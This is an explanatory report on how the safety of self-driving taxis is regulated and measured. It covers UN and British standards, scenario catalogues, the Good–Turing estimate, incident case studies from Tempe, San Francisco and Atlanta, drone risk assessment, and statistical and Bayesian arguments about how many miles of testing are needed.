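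London may have driverless taxis before then. Companies have been testing there and aim to start passenger services in 2026 under a separate permit. The government grants this permit, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must also consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, urged the authority to weigh each application carefully. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. It had heard from San Francisco's former transport director, who questioned the companies' claims. The committee also wants the government to give Transport for London the power to issue permits. The authority plans its own guidance on when it will consent, so a company may have to satisfy two public bodies with different criteria.

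### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. One, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

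Regulation No. 185 should enter into force around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. The British government also expected early 2027, although UN News said in June that the regulation would take effect in roughly one month.

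Under the regulation, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and must pose no unreasonable risk. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a law firm's outline, explains that the system must respond properly in normal traffic, in critical situations and when something fails. To show this, a manufacturer has to provide evidence of several kinds:

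- *A safety management system.* The company must have audited procedures for managing safety from design to the end of the system's life.
- *Credible test environments.* The company combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and must show that the results deserve trust. A simulator in which pedestrians never hesitate, for instance, might give a misleading picture of a crossing.
- *A safety case.* The company must submit one for scrutiny when it applies for approval.
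- *Monitoring in use.* The company must track the vehicles' performance on the road and report on it, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-related data.

According to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority therefore spends much of its effort judging a company's reasoning. A fixed test would be easier to apply, but in an open environment a company could tune its car to the test and learn little about situations the test leaves out.

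The company also has to reason about what "competent and careful" means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the wording Britain proposed in May 2026 for the official guidance. Under this proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They could compare the system with a reference driver (a model of a human with stated abilities) or assess its behaviour.

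The two methods can lead to opposite verdicts. Some respondents to the British call for evidence noted that courts regard 1.6 seconds as a reasonable reaction time for a human driver. Suppose one of the invented taxis is passing a row of parked cars at 25 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. A driver with that reaction time would travel almost 18 metres before braking, and would hit the pedestrian at full speed. The taxi reacts in half a second, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the pedestrian at about 13 miles an hour. It did well compared with the reference driver, but an assessor judging its behaviour could fail it for not slowing down beside the parked cars, since at 20 miles an hour it would have stopped in time.

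### China and the United States

China's representative told the UN forum that the country's rules build on the draft global regulation and go further. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers systems that can call on a person to take over (Level 3) and systems that need no such person within their operating limits (Level 4). If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 vehicle does not respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes, try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Engineers can test this requirement directly, but passing would not show how often the vehicle gets into situations that call for such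 a stop.

The US government supported the UN texts but has no comparable approval system. Its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited public comments on the global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). On 31 July it opened a second consultation, on topics for new guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management systems and driverless deployment among the topics. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, so NHTSA probably won't issue final guidance soon.

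### Does "careful and competent" define a level of safety?

Under the standard, a company could not use a low overall death rate to defend a car that habitually speeds past schools. It also could not claim success for matching the safety record of a population that includes drunk drivers.

Its defenders can also point out that behaviour is much easier to observe than injury. In the made-up figures from the start, the 1,000 taxis hit five people a year, or one every 10 million miles, and drove too fast for a hidden pedestrian at one in every hundred rows of parked cars. An assessor who watched a taxi pass 300 rows would have a 95% chance of seeing this fault at least once, assuming it occurs independently each time. That might take a few days, whereas measuring the injury rate would take the whole fleet a year, during which people would get hurt.

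To apply a standard without a number, an assessor has to know what to look for, and good behaviour during an assessment has to predict good behaviour elsewhere. The Department for Transport states that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and will improve road safety overall. It offers no evidence for the first claim. A driving test works for people partly because examiners already know a great deal about them. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in yellow, but an examiner cannot assume the same of software. Respondents to the call for evidence also warned that automated vehicles, because they vary less than people, might be consistently wrong in certain situations. Whether the vehicles improve road safety overall also depends on which journeys they replace.

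The principles also set no limit on how often a vehicle may break them. If each of the invented taxis ran a red light once in a million miles, the fleet would do so 50 times a year. Taken literally, the first principle forbids all 50, but no company could promise to prevent every one, and the government itself says expecting zero collisions would be unrealistic. Somebody therefore has to choose a tolerable rate. If the law doesn't set one, the manufacturer that writes the safety case and the official who accepts or rejects it will have to choose.

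Industry groups see this as an advantage. techUK, a British technology trade association, argues that no single metric suits every vehicle and set of operating limits, and that the UN approach lets manufacturers "define and demonstrate" how they meet the standard in a particular deployment. The argument has some merit, since a taxi in London and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers. Yet participants in the workshops did not want companies to set their own standards. Asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world outcomes such as collision data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. An independent auditor can check whether a company has met its own criterion, but needs some authority from outside the company to say that the criterion is too lax.

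The complaint that the standard is too low is hard to assess for the same reason. The government replies that careful and competent drivers are better than average, and that nobody has defined or can measure a higher standard. But it has not defined "careful and competent" in measurable terms either. Its better argument is that a stricter British rule would add to the international requirements and delay vehicles that might save lives. The number of lives saved would depend on how much safer the vehicles are than the drivers they replace, which the standard does not specify.

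"Careful and competent" therefore describes a way of driving and leaves others to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. That may be reasonable for a new technology. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework. In Britain, though, the minister's first annual report has to assess whether the fleet is as safe as careful and competent drivers, so officials will need an injury rate for those drivers. Crash records may show who was drunk or distracted, but officials would also need to know how many miles the careful drivers had covered.

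## Describing the environment and estimating what the description leaves out

Whether the law sets a numerical safety target or requires careful driving, a company has to work out where its vehicles will drive and what they will meet there. Engineers usually start by setting operating limits, then list the scenarios they expect within those limits.

### Operating limits

ISO 34503, a standard for describing operating limits, sorts them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). A real set of limits can be short. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, recorded the limits Uber had set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The cars could drive themselves only on routes Uber had mapped, including an 11.2-mile loop through the city.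 They could go up to 45 miles an hour on urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

Limits like these remove whole classes of hazard. A car that stays off motorways, for example, never has to merge at 70 miles an hour. But the limits mostly describe places and conditions, and many hazards are events. Uber's limits did not keep people from walking into the road.

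A limit also works only if someone or something detects that the car is about to cross it. Uber's software could not be switched on outside the mapped routes, but Uber relied on the person in the driving seat to judge the weather. In a driverless taxi, the software or staff elsewhere have to do that.

### Scenario catalogues

Engineers compile a catalogue of scenarios from accident reports, traffic recordings, the rules of the road and their own imagination, and computers can generate more. The German research project PEGASUS popularised three levels of detail for describing them. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars in front of a taxi. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a taxi speed of 10 to 30 miles an hour and a pedestrian appearing 5 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value so engineers can run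 it as a test.

The ranges make a catalogue enormous. If the parked-car scenario has six variable quantities and engineers try ten values of each, the scenario has a million concrete versions. They need fewer than 200 tests if they require only that every pair of values from different quantities occurs together at least once. These tests will expose a fault that depends on two conditions, such as high speed and a wet road, but may miss one that also requires a low sun.

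Coverage figures measure how much of the catalogue the tests have reached, so coverage can be 100% even when the catalogue omits hidden pedestrians, as in the hypothetical case from Braunschweig.

### The scheme of ISO 21448

To deal with such omissions, the standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead the system to behave hazardously. The table gives an example of each combination for the invented taxis.

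| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a marked crossing, and the taxi stops | A parked van hides a person, and the taxi is going too fast to stop |
| Unknown | Someone tows an odd trailer that nobody has listed, and the taxi keeps its distance anyway | A bus has a joint in the middle, and the taxi ignores the rear half |

The same scenario can be hazardous for one car and harmless for another. A flooded street endangers a car that drives into it but not one that stops at the edge.

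For known scenarios, engineers first look for weaknesses in the specification, the sensors and the software, and for the conditions that would trigger them. They then change the design or narrow the operating limits, and test again. If the change works, a known hazardous scenario is no longer hazardous.

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving long distances on public roads, running randomised tests and studying incidents involving other companies' vehicles. They add any they find to the known scenarios and treat them the same way. They can never show that they have found them all, so the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. To do this, they set a *validation target*, which is the amount of testing and the results that they will accept as showing that the criterion is met.

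Diagrams of the scheme usually show the unknown hazardous scenarios as an area that shrinks as work proceeds. Nobody can measure that area directly, because a scenario becomes known as soon as someone counts it. However, engineers can indirectly estimate how often a fleet will meet something new.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method during wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen.

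Suppose the taxi company has logged N unusual events and sorted them into kinds. Take out one event at random and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. If its kind occurred only once, there is no match, and the event would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The chance of picking such an event is the number of kinds seen exactly once, n₁, divided by N. This is the chance that an event is new to someone who has seen N − 1 others, and when N is large, one more event makes almost no difference. So

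P(next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ n₁ / N

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind *i* makes up a share pᵢ of all unusual events, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N events is the sum over all kinds of N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, where each term is the chance that an event is of kind *i* multiplied by the chance that kind *i* was absent from N − 1 earlier events. The method can be used even though the individual shares are unknown.

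Suppose the invented company has driven 10 million miles with safety drivers and logged one unusual event every 1,000 miles, or 10,000 in total. If 120 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event is of an unseen kind is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. The running fleet drives 50 million miles a year and meets 50,000 unusual events, so about 600 of them will be of kinds missing from the log. Some of these kinds will occur more than once, and the yearly number of such events will fall as engineers add the new kinds to the catalogue.

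Sampling error is a minor problem here. If another 50 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard formula puts the 95% margin at about 0.3 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 450 to 750 encounters a year.

The estimate does not show how dangerous encounters with unseen kinds are. If the fleet had to meet the European indicative figure, it would be allowed 0.2 deaths a year. Even if nothing else killed anyone, no more than one in 3,000 of these encounters could then be fatal. To argue that the taxis are that safe, the company would have to show that they respond well to things its engineers have not thought of. Slowing down for anything unfamiliar would help, but only when the software can detect that it is unfamiliar.

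### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed mixture, but in an open environment one cause can produce thousands of events at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day during a power cut in San Francisco. If the invented company added 7,000 dark lights to its log, the estimate would fall from 1.2% to 0.7%, although the company would have learned about only one kind of situation. Analysts could count the whole power cut as one event, but the log would then not show what happens when hundreds of taxis meet it at the same time.

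The mixture of situations also changes from place to place and over time. Ten million miles in a desert city contain no snowdrifts, so the estimate gives the chance of meeting something new in that city, but not in the next one. Even in one place, old data go out of date. The company could use only its most recent data, but a smaller log makes the estimate less precise.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a kind. If they file downed power lines, wet concrete and a fallen tree under "obstacle in the road", three kinds seen once become one kind seen three times. By merging categories until none has a single entry, they could reduce the estimate to zero without any change in the streets. Waymo's recalls raise the same difficulty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that by 29 June all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software for a fault involving construction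 zones. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A closed lane could be a new kind of situation or another version of the construction zone. A sensible rule would be to separate two events whenever the car needs a different ability to handle them, but engineers often learn which ability was missing only after something has gone wrong.

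Finally, an event enters the log only if the software or a person notices that it is unusual. Unnoticed events make the estimate too low, as do clustered events, a change of city and overly broad categories. Splitting categories too finely makes it too high, but a company seeking approval has little reason to do that. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that a catalogue is incomplete, while a low one is much weaker evidence that it is complete.

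### Why rare kinds multiply as fleets grow

Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, argues that each tenfold increase in fleet size turns a new set of quirks into real problems. With ten cars, a company does well if they drive down the road without hitting anything. With 100, it starts to see blocked streets, wet concrete and collisions with towed vehicles. With 1,000, it regularly meets unstructured situations that people can manage but the software can't.

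An invented set of oddities shows how this can happen even while the cars improve:

| Number of kinds | Each kind occurs once every | Events a year, 1,000 taxis | Events a year, 10,000 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million miles | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10 million miles | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 500 | 5,000 |

A fleet of 1,000 taxis meets each of the ten most common kinds of event about 50 times a year, often enough for engineers to study and fix them. The remaining kinds account for 1,500 events a year. A fleet of 10,000 taxis meets each of the next 100 kinds about 50 times a year, so engineers can fix those too, but the kinds still unsolved account for 10,000 events a year. The larger fleet has a third fewer unsolved events per mile, but the public sees almost seven times as many in total.

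The pattern depends on how quickly the number of kinds grows as they become rarer, which nobody has measured for city driving. If there were only ten kinds in each row, the rarest would hardly matter. A company can use the Good–Turing estimate to check for the pattern. If its fleet grows tenfold, the chance that an unusual event is of an unseen kind must fall to a tenth of its earlier value to keep the yearly number of such events constant, which for the invented fleet means from 1.2% to 0.12%.

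Koopman thinks some failures cannot be excused by rarity. When a grass fire near San Francisco closed a road, a Waymo car with a passenger could not handle the situation, and a police officer had to get in and move it. He points out that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. Jaywalking, power cuts and floods are just as familiar, yet each has exposed a fault in a company's description of the environment.

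### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. Fortune (2019) quoted an early finding by investigators that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's more exact final report, the software predicted where an object would go from its type, the usual goal of that type, and its recent movements. It assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crossing. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only by tracking their movements while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

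The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car could have stopped within about 29 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her previous movements. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it could predict that a cyclist in a traffic lane would ride along it.

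With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if this would prevent the crash altogether. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the faulty description was one cause among several.

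Accident records would not have alerted Uber to this stretch of road, since ten years of crash history contained no pedestrian deaths or injuries there. A visit might have, because bricks on the central reservation formed what looked like a footpath, despite signs telling people not to cross. In a 24-hour count that June, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of road, though a concert nearby probably raised the number.

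Adding "pedestrian crosses away from a crossing" to a catalogue might not have been enough either, because the car could have passed that test with someone walking empty-handed and still have failed with someone pushing a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which helps with any object that is hard to classify, whether or not it is in the catalogue.

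### San Francisco: hundreds of cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. By the end of the evening it had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

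City records show that the delays also affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes its count is too low because staff responding to an emergency have more urgent work than reporting these incidents.

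Waymo's description of a single junction with its traffic lights out was largely right, but it left out what would happen when hundreds of cars needed the same remote workers at once. Suppose the invented company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and a power cut makes each of its 1,000 taxis ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving. The taxis initially send 50 requests a minute, so a queue grows until about 200 taxis are standing still at any moment, each waiting five minutes for an answer. Repeated tests with one taxi at one dark light would never reveal this.

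Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they worked during smaller power cuts. The growth of its fleet made the arrangement unsafe to rely on. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell cars that a whole area has lost power. The company called the evening a "novel challenge". San Francisco, which has planned for a major earthquake for years, replied that large power cuts and earthquakes will happen whatever the industry calls them. The city wants regulators to require operators to have emergency plans, update them as their fleets grow, and test them in exercises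 with the city.

### The flood recall: a limit the cars could not keep

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives Waymo's description of the defect, which is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In San Antonio, where Waymo suspended its service in late April, flood water had swept an empty car into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026).

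In ISO 21448's terms, this was now a known hazardous scenario. Waymo had no finished repair, so the same day it narrowed the cars' operating limits. It changed their maps and added weather controls to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development.

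The restriction failed nine days later, on 20 May, when storms flooded parts of Atlanta and an empty Waymo got stuck. The company told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. It said such alerts were only one of several inputs to its weather monitoring, but evidently the other inputs did not keep the cars away in time either. An AJC journalist was in a Waymo that got stuck three times on one journey. It pulled into a flooded church car park, drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Waymo halted its service in five cities according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, or six according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

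Narrowing the operating limits is a legitimate way to deal with a known hazard, and it is quicker than rewriting software. But Waymo had to rely on predicting where water would be, because its cars could not be trusted to stop when they reached it. The prediction came too late in Atlanta, and a restriction on fast roads would not cover a car park. A limit based on weather would also not exclude a flood without rain, such as one from a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and Waymo did not answer.

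### Drones: limiting who is exposed

Drone regulators face much the same problem, since nobody can list every gust, bird or radio fault that might bring an aircraft down. Their main method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), concentrates on how many people a crash could hurt. JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities that produces SORA, published the current version in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

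The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the flight. In the air, it is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and per billion where air traffic controllers do so. An operator works through ten steps:

1. Describe the planned operation.
2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
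3. Lower that class, if possible, with protective measures such as flying when fewer people are about or softening the impact.
4. Find the air risk class from the type of airspace.
5. Lower it by restricting where and when the drone flies.
6. Provide a way of detecting and avoiding other aircraft, to deal with the collision risk that remains.
7. Combine the ground and air classes into an assurance level from I to VI.
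8. Make sure that a drone out of control does not reach neighbouring areas where more people may be at risk.
9. Meet 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as design, maintenance and human error, as strictly as the assurance level demands.
10. Put the evidence together for the authority.

A drone's ground risk class depends heavily on how many people are below it. CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* reproduces a table in which a drone up to a metre across, flying at up to 25 metres per second, starts in class 2 over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in density adds one class, up to class 7 above 50,000 people per square kilometre. If an operation is still above class 7 after the protective measures, SORA does not apply and the operator needs the stricter certification used for higher-risk aircraft.

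As a simplified example, suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, that area contains 0.05 people on average. To meet the ground target, the operator may lose control no more than once in 50,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, the limit is once in 500 hours. These limits cover losses of control from every cause, including causes no engineer anticipated.

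The operator still needs evidence that the drone achieves the permitted rate, and SORA requires more evidence as the risk rises. At levels I to III, an authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. At level IV, EASA must verify the design, and levels V and VI require a full type certificate. The safety of people on the ground at the lower levels therefore depends heavily on there being few of them.

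SORA still requires a description of the surroundings, but it replaces a long list of events with a few quantities, chiefly the density of people and the type of airspace. These can be wrong, as when a density map shows an empty field on the day of a festival. Counting people is also less useful when a crash can set off something larger. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where the worst outcome of a collision is a fire or an explosion. SORA does not cover damage to critical infrastructure, which needs a separate assessment, or drones that carry passengers.

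Robotaxis can use only part of this approach. If the ground target applied to the invented fleet, it would allow two deaths a year over 2 million hours on the road, ten times as many as the European figure for automated cars. The taxis also have to drive in populated areas, because their passengers live there. A company can start with a few cars at low speed on quiet streets, and can always keep its taxis slow beside parked vehicles, but it loses much of the protection of low exposure as it expands into the busy parts of a city.

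## Measuring safety from miles driven

A company that cannot list every hazard in a city can still measure safety by running its self-driving taxis there and counting the people they injure. On real streets, the taxis meet the hazards its engineers missed, as often as those hazards actually occur. But deaths are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving, and the result describes the cars and streets as they were when the miles were driven.

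### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, and each mile carries the same small risk whatever happened before. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

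n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To rule out a given death rate with 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate without having a death. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to cars. It used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

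As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence means a fleet with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of a record this clean. It does not mean the fleet is 95% likely to be safe enough, because that probability also depends on how likely this seemed before the test.

The table applies the formula to several possible acceptance criteria, at 95% confidence.

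| Criterion | Driving needed without a death or failure | Time for the 1,000 invented taxis |
|---|---|---|
| US rate used by Kalra and Paddock | 275 million miles | 5.5 years |
| Five times as safe as US drivers in 2022 | 1.1 billion miles | 22 years |
| European indicative figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours | 15 years |
| Aviation limit for one failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 1,500 years |

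Any death during the test raises the requirement. With one death, the fleet needs 435 million miles to rule out the US rate, and with two it needs 578 million.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A fleet only 20% safer than human drivers will kill people during the test, so the tester has to tell two similar death counts apart. Over a billion miles, human drivers at Kalra and Paddock's rate would cause about 10.9 deaths and the fleet about 8.7. That difference of 2.2 deaths is smaller than the roughly 3 deaths by which the fleet's count would typically vary by chance.

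More driving helps slowly, because the gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the typical variation grows only with their square root. At 5 billion miles, the gap is 10.9 deaths and the typical variation is 6.6, which is just enough for 95% confidence if the fleet has the expected number of deaths. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the invented fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 220 years.

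Large improvements are much easier to show. Suppose a fleet is five times as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles by the 2024 estimate. Over 525 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average and would have only a 5% chance of causing two or fewer. The fleet would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, which would show that it is safer than human drivers, though not that it is five times as safe.

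### One failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 examined whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not do it. The three billion hours of testing required would take one machine about 340,000 years and 1,000 machines more than three centuries.

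Running several separately written programs side by side does little to shorten the test. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that programmers working separately can make similar mistakes. Showing that the failures are independent enough would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

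Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They derived the rule of thumb that if a tester starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, and the software runs for t hours without failing, it has a one-half chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that the software will run for ten more years without failing, and almost no evidence that it will do so for 100,000 years.

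They did not conclude that such software must be unsafe. It might well achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but its makers would need other evidence to show this, such as the quality of the design or mathematical proof, and nobody knew how to derive such a rate from that evidence.

### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics can combine road testing with other evidence. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete set of starting probabilities, which no assessor can justify in detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs much less and fills in the rest with the least favourable assumptions.

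In a simple version, the company needs to show that its death rate is no higher than p. Its engineers aimed for a lower rate, ε. An assessor who has studied the design and the earlier tests gives a probability θ that they achieved it. The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a good fleet is only just good enough, and the rest just above p, where a bad fleet is most likely to pass. After n miles without a death, the odds that the fleet is good have grown by a factor of e^((p − ε)n). To reach confidence C, the fleet therefore needs

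n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose the criterion p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the engineers' goal ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the engineers reached their goal needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the fleet meets the criterion. This is a little over a quarter of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

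An assessor who starts 95% sure the fleet is safe needs no road testing, one who starts 50% sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts 10% sure needs 524 million. The last two figures can exceed the classical one because the Bayesian assessor is making a stronger claim, about how likely the fleet is to be safe.

The reduction in required miles therefore comes from the starting belief, and two honest assessors could reach estimates that differ by a factor of four. Their beliefs would rest partly on simulation and a description of the streets, so an omission from the description could make them overconfident. However, the method makes their disagreement visible because each assessor has to state and defend a probability.

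### What the formulas assume

Like the zero-failure formula, the simplest version of conservative Bayesian inference applies to tests without failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to tests with failures. This matters for cars because any large fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash.

The formulas also treat miles as independent, which can be unrealistic. During the San Francisco power cut, hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets an assessor express doubt about independence by giving a probability that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

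All these calculations are valid only if the software and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. Suppose the invented company updates its software every month, or about every 4.2 million miles. If it counts only the miles since the last update and nobody has died, it can rule out a rate above 72 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 60 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, it has to argue that the new software is at least as safe as the old, which the mileage alone cannot show.

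Surroundings matter in the same way, so a company that had driven 275 million miles in Phoenix would need a further argument to apply the result to Boston in January.

### Waymo's record

In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles but not how far the vehicles drive. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

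Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It sorted crashes into eleven types and compared them with police records and state mileage figures for the same areas. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction was at junctions, where injury-causing collisions between vehicles were 96% less frequent.

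Waymo (2026) released figures on 24 September 2026 covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the number of crashes of each kind. The first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
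|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Luck cannot explain these differences. Even for serious crashes, Waymo's count of three is far enough below 58 that the true reduction is probably at least 85%. Three may be an undercount, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report. But if nine more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 79%.

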